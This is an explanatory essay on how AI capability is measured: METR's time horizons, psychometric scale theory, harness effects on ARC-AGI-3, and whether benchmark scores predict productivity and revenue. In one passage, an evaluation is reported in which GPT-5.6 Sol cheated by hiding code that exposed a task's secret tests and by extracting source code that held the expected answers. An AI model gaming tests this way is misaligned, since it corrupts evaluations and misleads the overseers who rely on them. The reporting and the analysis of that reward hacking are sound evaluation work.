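METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of tasks in advance instead of estimating it from the models' scores. It pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the time people needed. The *time horizon* is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a chosen success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the time horizon is not how long a system can work by itself. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

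The curve is an item response model in which the difficulty of a task is the logarithm of its length:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs to complete the task, $h$ is the system's 50% horizon, and $s$ is how much the logarithm of the odds of success falls each time $t$ doubles. Each AI system has its own slope $s$, whereas in the ECI each benchmark has its own slope.

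On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The longer time is 10.7 times the shorter, or 3.42 doublings. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The slope is therefore

$$s = \frac{1.386}{3.42} \approx 0.41$$

An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes, so the logarithm of the odds is $-0.41 \times 0.73 \approx -0.30$, and the predicted success rate is 43%.

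Suppose a tester writes 100 new eight-hour tasks of the same kind and runs Opus 4.5 once on each. If the 43% figure is right, the number of successes should fall between about 33 and 53 in 95% of such trials, so 20 or 70 successes would be strong evidence against it. The tasks have to be different because running one task 100 times might produce 100 successes or none without contradicting the curve. METR found, for example, that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

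METR's newer set of tasks gives a slightly different curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these horizons from METR's data file. The last column extends each curve to a 90% success rate.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 90% horizon (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 18 minutes |

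The new figures for Opus 4.5 imply a 41% chance of success on an eight-hour task, close to the earlier 43%, even though its 80% horizon has nearly doubled. Opus 4.6 looks twice as capable as GPT-5.2 at the 50% level, but the two are almost equal at 80%, and GPT-5.2 is ahead at 90%. The estimates are too uncertain to show that the order really changes, but they show that a model's lead can depend on how reliable its user needs it to be.

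Time horizons and ECI scores mostly agree. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizon, and that each extra unit of ability corresponded to a horizon about 40 times as long. If this relationship still holds, Astra's lead of two ECI points over Fable 5.1 would correspond to a horizon about a third longer.

### Order, distance and acceleration

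In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified measurement scales by which changes to their numbers leave the meaning intact. A *nominal* scale only labels things, like the numbers on football shirts. An *ordinal* scale ranks them, like places in a race, so the numbers can change in any way that preserves their order. On an *interval* scale, such as Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere on the scale, so only the zero and the unit can change. A *ratio* scale, such as length or time, has a true zero, so only the unit can change.

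Someone who says that a new model is better than an old one needs only an ordinal scale. Someone who says that progress has accelerated is comparing differences, so they need at least an interval scale. The ECI looks like one, because the item response model leaves only its zero and unit open. But this depends on using that particular formula. Replace every ability with $\varphi = e^{\theta}$ and every difficulty with $\beta = e^{b}$, and the formula becomes

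$$P = \frac{\varphi^a}{\varphi^a+\beta^a}$$

This version predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. Now take four models released a year apart:

| | First model | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability $\theta$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability $\varphi$ | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20.1 |

The order is the same in both rows, but progress is steady in the first and accelerates in the second. We couldn't determine which row is right from any benchmark result. Time horizons have the same ambiguity. If they go from one hour to two, four and eight, progress accelerates when measured in hours but is steady when measured in doublings.

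Some comparisons of speed hold on every scale that keeps the models in the same order. If one company took twelve months to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's and a second company took eight, the second was faster on all of these scales. But a comparison between different stretches of the scale, such as the progress made in 2024 and in 2026, can depend on which scale is used.

### Michell's objection and how to test it

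The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that psychologists assume they are measuring quantities without testing whether they are. We can test this for length by laying two rods end to end and checking that their lengths add up. Abilities might also be quantities, or they might only have an order, and Michell thinks we need evidence to decide which. Stevens made the assumption easier by defining measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, since any scoring system satisfies that definition.

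Nobody can lay two abilities end to end. But in 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that one can test for quantity without joining objects together, if two attributes jointly produce a result. Their theory is called *additive conjoint measurement*. In our case the attributes are the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and the result is the success rate. If a success rate depends only on ability minus difficulty, then certain patterns are impossible, whatever the shape of the curve. Here are three imaginary models on three tasks:

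| | Task X | Task Y | Task Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 45% |
| Model B | 55% | 50% | 40% |
| Model C | 50% | 35% | 30% |

No set of abilities and difficulties can produce this table by subtraction, even though the models rank A, B, C on every task and every model scores highest on X and lowest on Z. A does better on Y than B does on X, so A's lead over B in ability must be bigger than the step in difficulty from X to Y. Likewise, B does better on Z than C does on Y, so B's lead over C must be bigger than the step from Y to Z. Together, these mean that A's lead over C must be bigger than the step from X to Z, so A should do better on Z than C does on X. But A scores 45% on Z, below C's 50% on X.

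Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, notes that researchers can test such conditions on AI systems because they can observe success rates. A tester can give a model the same question a hundred times and expect a fresh answer each time, which a psychologist can hardly do with a person. Detecting small differences still takes many runs, and a violation of the conditions may only mean that the tasks draw on more than one ability.

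The strictest item response model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives every item the same slope. *Psychometric Approach* notes that people often treat it as just the simplest member of the family, with one number per item, but it has a special property. If we set the slope to 1 and subtract one model's log odds from another's, the difficulty disappears:

$$\ln\frac{P_1}{1-P_1}-\ln\frac{P_2}{1-P_2}=\theta_1-\theta_2$$

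The distance between two models is then the same whichever task we use to measure it. Rasch's followers therefore claim that his model produces true interval scales. This claim goes further than fitting a curve because data can refute it, for instance by violating the condition in the table of three models.

Michell replied that if luck played no part, every system would pass all tasks below its ability and fail all those above it, and we could infer only an order from the results, not distances. The distances in Rasch's model therefore come entirely from how unreliably the systems perform, and it seems odd that removing error should lose us information about ability. He has a point, but unreliable performance can be informative if the unreliability follows a law, and a good fit to one S-shaped curve doesn't settle whether it does.

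The ECI doesn't meet Rasch's condition, because its benchmarks have different slopes. Ho and colleagues also tried a formula in which scores rise in a straight line from 0% to 100%. It fitted as well as the S-shaped one, accounting for 87% of the variance compared with 86%. The choice of formula affects the measured distances between models. Suppose four successive models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark. With the S-shaped curve and a slope of 1, each is about one unit better than the last. With the straight line, the steps shrink from 23 points to 15 and then 7. Using many benchmarks of different difficulty reduces this problem, because a model near the top of one will be near the middle of another.

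Even if the data passed every test, we would still have to choose between adding abilities and multiplying them, as $\theta$ and $\varphi$ illustrate. Physicists have the same choice with length, and they use the scale on which their other laws are simple. Ho and colleagues can offer a little support of this kind, because the abilities they estimate rise roughly linearly with time and with the logarithm of training compute, even though neither is in their formula.

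These doubts bear on two reports of acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. But when they ran their detector on artificial data with no acceleration, it still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. In November 2026 METR reported on Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump, with no change in the rate of progress, can explain the public models' scores, and that this explanation fails only when unreleased models are included.

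The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allows for noise in the scores, but presumably not for a different choice of scale. A different scale would make progress look steady only if it shrank distances at the top alone, which would be arbitrary without a reason. One possible reason is that the fewest benchmarks can still tell models apart at the top. Ho and colleagues suspected that they were overestimating the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which hardly any model had yet done well. The estimate of 1.9 is decent evidence that Anthropic's models began to pass hard benchmarks sooner than the earlier trend implied. Calling this "two years of progress in one" also assumes that a point at the top of the scale is worth as much as a point lower down.

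### What an hour measures

Time horizons use a familiar, fixed unit, but they may not avoid these problems because they measure how long tasks take people. That can be a poor guide to how hard the tasks are for an AI system. Similarly, the walking times on signposts in the Alps are a good guide to difficulty for walkers but a poor one for cyclists, who find ten flat miles easier than one staircase. A task that takes a person all day because it requires a lot of typing may be trivial for an AI system.

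Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how closely task length matches difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He estimated the relation from the data instead of assuming that every doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rose with length. Outside that range, each doubling added a fairly constant amount. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. His estimates also predicted successes and failures on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's straight line did. So part of METR's formula has already failed the kind of test that the eight-hour prediction calls for.

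*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. If a doubling was easier for AI while horizons were below half an hour, even a constant doubling time would mean that progress, measured by difficulty for AI, sped up once horizons passed that length.

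The hours are also uncertain. METR averages the times of people who succeeded, and it notes that they lacked the background an employee would have, so its figures are probably too high for an insider. But it leaves out people who gave up, and ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the recorded times are wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

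Doubling times moved by less than 10% in all of these checks. This is expected, because if every task really takes 2.3 times as long as recorded, every horizon is also 2.3 times as long and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would appear to grow more slowly than they really do. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

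A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Horizons also depend on whether the model can write out its reasoning. *Think Fast*, a separate study, measures horizons on tasks that models must answer without doing so. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's 50% horizon under that restriction is probably 15 to 40 minutes.

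### Too few long tasks

To fit a curve that predicts an AI system's success from task length, evaluators need tasks that the system fails. By early 2026 METR was running out of such tasks. In January it enlarged its set to include 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only 5 of those and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026).

Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in February, and its 95% interval ran from about 5 hours to more than 60. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that its apparent leap above the trend might be a statistical artefact. METR called the measurement extremely noisy, and METR's David Rein wrote that "we really mean it". In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

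A month later the problem was cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model exploiting faults in the test environment more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. For instance, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

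| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The longest figure is about 24 times the shortest, or 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule changes the estimate by as much as a year and a half of progress would. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

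The usual rule is right for a claim about which assigned tasks Sol will complete as instructed, because an answer obtained by cheating is not what the tester asked for. But Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. Excluding the cheating attempts doesn't solve this, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks METR most needed. It would be better to close the loopholes and run the model again.

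In METR's larger update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that require judgement, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. In one new task, models had to design an evaluation for METR's researchers to use. The researchers judged none of the designs useful, and a task that every model fails can't show which model is ahead.

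### One model, two sets of software

At the other end of the range, a model can do so well on a benchmark that small differences look huge. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores came from different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, while the Provider Adapter also keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort:

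| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. The order of the settings also differs between the columns. An item response model with a slope of 1 would treat the rise from 98.4% to 99.9% as 2.8 units of ability and the rise from 17.5% to 62.7% as only 2.1, so a few puzzles at the top of the range would count for more than almost half the benchmark in the middle.

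The effect of the harness was unsurprising, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar gain for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. But after Astra's release, many people compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made this comparison. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

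ARC Prize now reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter measures what a customer could get from Astra with the features OpenAI built for it. Anyone combining benchmarks into an index has to choose one kind of score or risk mixing the two. Ho and colleagues took the highest score when a model had several from different settings, and they acknowledge that their outside sources generally don't test all models with the same software. If one company publishes a score from its best harness and another doesn't, part of the gap between their models on the scale comes from the difference in software.

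## Whether capability scores predict results outside the tests

A firm that chooses the higher-scoring of two models expects it to get more of the firm's work done. Testing this requires at least two models with different scores. Most studies of AI at work instead compare people who have AI with people who don't, so they can show that AI helps, but not that a higher-scoring model would have helped more.

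### Work that clients pay for

OpenAI built the benchmark GDPval to resemble paid work. Its tasks come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Graders from the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The usual score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the model's work to be at least as good.

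GDPval compares models of different capability, so we can set its results beside the ECI scores that Epoch AI listed for those models in September 2026. The first three GDPval figures below come from the original study, and OpenAI announced the other two in December 2025 and March 2026.

| Model | ECI | At least as good as the professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 129 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 144 | 48% |
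| GPT-5 | 150 | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 153 | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 156 | 83% |

The index correctly predicts that GPT-4o will do much worse than the rest. It also puts GPT-5 almost six points above Opus 4.1, but the graders preferred Opus 4.1, partly for its formatting and layout.

It also poorly predicts how much better a new model will be. Suppose that in autumn 2025 a forecaster had fitted an S-shaped curve to the results of GPT-4o and GPT-5 and extended it to 156, GPT-5.4's capability score. The forecast would have been 50% on GDPval, but GPT-5.4 reached 83%. One possible reason is that GDPval was public by then, so OpenAI could train its models for this kind of work. If so, the earlier distinction between two kinds of coaching applies, and we would need to know whether the training also made the models better at other work.

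More recent tests of office work also show improvement. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, reported that GPT-6 Astra had gained about 90 Elo points on a test of long knowledge-work projects. A model 90 points ahead of another should win about 63% of comparisons, by the formula used in chess.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, such as animations, architectural drawings and small games. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. An agent passed a project if evaluators thought a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects (six) and GPT-5 passed 1.7% (four). These figures are over a year old, and the passes are too few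 to rank the agents.

Still, GPT-5 matched professionals on 39% of the paid tasks in GDPval and under 2% of a set of freelance projects in the same autumn. GDPval's tasks come with complete instructions and the necessary files, while many of the freelance projects were longer and involved video, sound or three-dimensional models. A client who knew only GPT-5's position on a general scale couldn't have known which result to expect.

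### Programmers with and without AI

In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced open-source developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they took 19% longer. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

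According to the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, a study METR ran after this trial found that developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might forbid it. If better models help more, we would expect this change from a slowdown to a speedup, but the developers and their tasks had also changed, and neither study randomly assigned people to different models.

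In Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, reported speedups have risen with successive models. In September 2025, heavy users of its coding tool reported working 1.25 times as fast with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Seven months later, staff reported working 4 times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Futures Project measures progress by the speedup minus one, which rose from 0.25 to 3, or more than three doublings. It acknowledges that employees probably overestimate the speedup, but argues that this matters little unless they have started to overestimate it more.

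METR's trial suggests that errors in self-reported speedups might matter. Its developers believed they had saved 20% of their time, which means working 1.25 times as fast, the same speedup that Anthropic's staff reported in their first survey. They had actually worked 0.84 times as fast. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same proportion in both surveys, the true figures were 0.84 and 2.7. The improvement would still be large, but the uplift minus one would start below zero and so have no doubling time.

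Faster coding also doesn't necessarily produce more finished software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company with a "2x" mandate, without a randomised control group. The developers submit their code as *pull requests*, proposed changes that colleagues review before the code goes into the product. AI came to write about 90% of these, and their number rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level.

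The number of people reviewing pull requests rose only 1.5-fold, and the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. These figures imply that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, while about nine times as many received no human review. Automated reviews partly made up for this.

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. They measured the effect of using AI at all, so we can't infer from their result what another ten points on the ECI would do to releases. But it does show that the measured effect of AI on output depends heavily on whether one counts code, releases or downloads.

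### Research and laboratory work

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores about three points higher on the ECI, had a similar outcome. Both models have known scores, but a single repeat isn't enough to estimate how much difference three points make. The study does suggest that a model can handle the programming in a research project without being able to judge which findings are worth reporting.

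In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised biology trial of 153 novices. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

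Those models did well on written biology tests, and the trial is too weak to show that the tests predict nothing about the laboratory. With so few successes, it would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate, and the group with AI did better on four of the five separate tasks. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, although this difference could also be due to chance. Since everyone in the AI group had much the same models, the trial also can't show whether a better model would have helped them more.

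### Ten times the revenue for every 15 points

The AI Futures Project has published a relation between a general score and an outcome that is precise enough to test. In August 2026 it observed that revenue had so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The revenue is that of the leading AI developer, expressed as a *run rate*, which means recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. As a formula,

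$$\frac{\text{later revenue}}{\text{earlier revenue}} = 10^{\,(\text{rise in ECI})/15}$$

GPT-5 scored 150 when it came out in August 2025, and Astra scored about 167 in September 2026, so the formula predicts growth by a factor of $10^{17/15}$, or 13.6. (Epoch AI's estimates for Astra differ slightly, and a score of 166 would make the factor 11.7.) *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives a run rate of $13 billion in August 2025 for OpenAI, then the larger company. The formula therefore predicts a run rate of about $177 billion for the leading company by late September 2026.

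| Late September 2026 | Run rate, billions of dollars | Multiple of 13 billion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 177 | 13.6 | |
| OpenAI, first report | nearly 70 | 5.4 | Unnamed sources, unconfirmed |
| OpenAI, later report | about 50 | 3.8 | Unnamed sources, unconfirmed |
| Anthropic | about 82 | 6.3 | Calculated from the company's filing |

The two reports about OpenAI conflict. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, gives the higher figure. The lower one comes from *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026), which reprints a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

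We can check which is more plausible. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports, again from an unnamed source, that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost 50% more than in the second. That is an average rate of $40 billion a year. If revenue grew steadily throughout the quarter, the rate at the end was

$$40 \times \frac{\ln 1.5}{1 - 1/1.5} \approx 49$$

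billion dollars. So the lower report fits the quarterly figure, and the $70 billion was either wrong or counted something else.

The same calculation gives about $82 billion for Anthropic. The company reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in its stock-market filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), about 47% more than in the second quarter.

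On any of these figures, revenue grew less than half as much as the formula predicts. The AI Futures Project had noted that the formula ignores profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to customers. It also expected growth to slow, so its median forecasts assumed that revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year. With the ECI rising 15 points a year, revenue would grow by a factor of about 6 to 9 over 17 points, and Anthropic's 6.3 is just inside this range. However, this match is weak evidence because most of the period had already passed when the group published its numbers.

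A true test of advance prediction would use later scores. According to the formula, the rise from 167 to 174, the score of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, should almost triple the leading company's revenue, but the formula doesn't specify how soon. Without a deadline, its defenders can respond to any disappointing quarter by saying the increase will come later.

### Two lines that both go up

Even a perfect fit would not have shown that capability drives revenue. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years while the ECI rose about 15 points a year. Dividing the first trend by the second gives "tenfold per 15 points." While both trends hold, a forecaster who predicts tenfold growth every year will do as well as one who uses the ECI.

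The score counts as a predictor of revenue only if revenue grows faster when the score rises faster. The table below compares the rise in the best available ECI score with the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which You and Bye use to remove the effect of one company overtaking the other.

| Period | Rise in best ECI score | Predicted revenue growth | Actual revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|
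| 2024 | 16.5 points | 12.5-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 2025 | 12.4 points | 6.7-fold | 4.6-fold |
| January to August 2026 | 7.4 points | 3.1-fold | 3.5-fold |

Scores rose most in the year when revenue grew least. The formula could still hold if revenue lags behind capability, which is plausible because customers need time to adopt a new model and more than three quarters of the 2024 rise in scores came after August. But with three periods, one could make almost any relation fit by choosing the lag.

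The formula fits comparisons between companies less well. You and Bye suggest that Anthropic's growth in early 2026 came from coding agents crossing a critical threshold at about the time of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 has an ECI score of 149.97, almost the same as the 150.00 of GPT-5, which is three and a half months older. If Opus 4.5 did cross a threshold that changed what customers would pay for, the general score doesn't reflect it. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The formula would predict that 13.6-fold increase from a 17-point rise in score. But Anthropic's best score rose by only about 13 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.6 a year later. The formula predicts a 7.6-fold increase from a rise of that size.

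For smaller developers the error is the opposite, because their scores predict more revenue than they earn. In November 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 3.5 points below that month's GPT-5.1. The AI Futures Project meant its formula only for the leading company, but if revenue depended on scores alone, Moonshot would have earned over half as much as OpenAI. You and Bye estimate that every dedicated model developer except OpenAI and Anthropic earned less than $1 billion a year, whereas OpenAI earned about $21 billion.

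Revenue also changes for reasons unrelated to what a model can do. Anthropic books the full price of Claude sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI books only its own share of such sales. OpenAI has also cut prices and started to sell advertising. Its flat revenue in the autumn is weak evidence about its newest model, GPT-6.2. Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that the model came out on 17 November, so the end-of-month figure includes only two weeks of its sales. OpenAI had also undercharged most users for it by mistake.

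### Between the score and the result

Suppose a model completes 95% of the tasks in a benchmark, and a firm wants to use it for jobs that each consist of ten steps about as hard as a benchmark task. If the steps succeed or fail independently and one error ruins the job, the model completes $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the jobs. This estimate assumes that the benchmark's tasks resemble the firm's. They often don't, because benchmark designers prefer tasks with complete instructions and answers that are easy to check, while a firm's jobs tend to depend on context from earlier work, such as what a client said last year.

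An employee then has to find out which 60% of the jobs the model got right. If checking each job takes an hour and she redoes every failed one herself, the average job takes $1 + 0.4 \times 4 = 2.6$ hours instead of four. If checking took two and a half hours, using the model would be slower than doing the jobs herself.

Checking AI's work seems to take longer than checking people's. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, AI-written pull requests were just as likely to be good enough to merge, but after the mandate they took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval, even allowing for their larger size. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

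Next, the firm's employees have to use the model. If they use it for half of these jobs, the average rises to 3.3 hours. Adoption can be slow even when models improve quickly. Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that the share of American businesses paying for AI, as measured by the payments company Ramp, rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August, to 56.1%. It also reports that large firms in particular have struggled to fit AI into complex organisations.

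Finally, these jobs are only part of the work of getting a product to a customer. If they make up 40% of that work, and meetings, approvals and sales take as long as before, the firm saves about 7% of its total time. A better model that completes 98% of the benchmark would complete 82% of the ten-step jobs, and the total saving would rise to 11%. A three-point gain on the benchmark therefore adds 22 points to the success rate on whole jobs, but only four to the share of time the firm saves. Another firm, with longer jobs or more enthusiastic employees, would get quite different numbers from the same two models.

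The last step could account for the gap that Demirer and colleagues found. If writing code had been about 36% of the work behind each release, and AI made that part 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by 30%, as they did. This is only an illustration, because more coding activity is not the same as faster coding. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Buried in OpenAI’s latest research* that OpenAI's own report on business use found no correlation between how much firms used AI and their revenue per employee. The last step may also help explain that result, though the comparison is weak evidence in either direction because firms differ in many other ways.

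### Random assignment to models

To isolate what a higher score contributes, researchers would have to write down their predictions, then randomly assign several models with known scores to the same real tasks.

The economist Ali Merali has come close to testing whether capability scores predict results outside the tests. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, each with one of 13 models or with none. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, they finished 12.3% faster and received better grades. In a second experiment, with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%. Merali registered both experiments in advance. They are good evidence that better models help people more, at least on short, well-defined tasks, but the gains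 in the second experiment were smaller when the work required the model to use tools. Merali also related the results to training compute and the passage of time, so someone would still have to look up the models' ECI scores and check whether they predict the time saved any better.

An experiment on longer jobs would need to be large. If one model completes 50% of a firm's jobs and a better one 60%, researchers need nearly 400 jobs per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. When models work alone, researchers can use far fewer jobs by giving every job to every model. That doesn't work for people assisted by AI, because people learn from doing a job the first time. Every model should have the same software, budget and time limit, and the graders shouldn't know which model did which job.

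The choice of models matters as much as the number of jobs, because newer models usually have higher scores, which makes it hard to tell whether the score or the release date predicts success. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Inkling-Small, from the company Thinking Machines, all have ECI scores of about 150, but they came out in August 2025, November 2025 and July 2026. If ECI scores predict success on the jobs, the three should complete about the same share. GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 all came out in December 2025, with scores of 144, 146 and 153, so GPT-5.2 should complete clearly more than the other two. A forecaster who relies on release dates would instead predict differences in the first group and none in the second. If this forecaster and one who relies on ECI scores both write down a probability of success for every model and job before the work starts, the logarithmic score will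 show whose forecasts were better.

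## Defining general AI by outcomes in forecasting questions

Forecasters can compare their logarithmic scores only if they agree afterwards on whether the event happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* gives "Will 2027 be especially hot?" as an example of a weak question. A better question is whether NASA's temperature data will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record, because NASA will publish the answer. Nobody publishes such a record for general intelligence, so anyone who asks when AI will have it must specify what would count as general intelligence.

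### Four criteria for "weakly general AI"

The forecasting website Metaculus has run such a question since January 2020. *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* originally defined AGI as a single unified software system that meets four criteria, each easy for a typical college-educated person to meet. Metaculus has kept the question open but now calls such a system only "weakly general".

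The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest in which judges typed messages to a person and a program and tried to tell which was which. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls this the hardest criterion because it is the only adversarial one. Unlike a fixed exam, a judge can probe for whatever the program does badly. But the result depends heavily on the judges. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* mentions a test in which judges picked the AI as the human 73% of the time. If they couldn't tell the difference, they would have picked it about half the time. They evidently noticed a difference but mistook the AI for the human, so the result is better evidence about their idea of a person than about the AI's intelligence.

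The system must also score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader must work out what "it" refers to. According to OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, the test was meant to defeat systems that rely on statistics from large collections of text, but such statistics worked far better than expected.

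The system must also match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. The limit on training data is meant to rule out memorisation, but outsiders can seldom check it. Read strictly, it could also disqualify a model that was trained on ten or more exams but would get nearly full marks on a new one.

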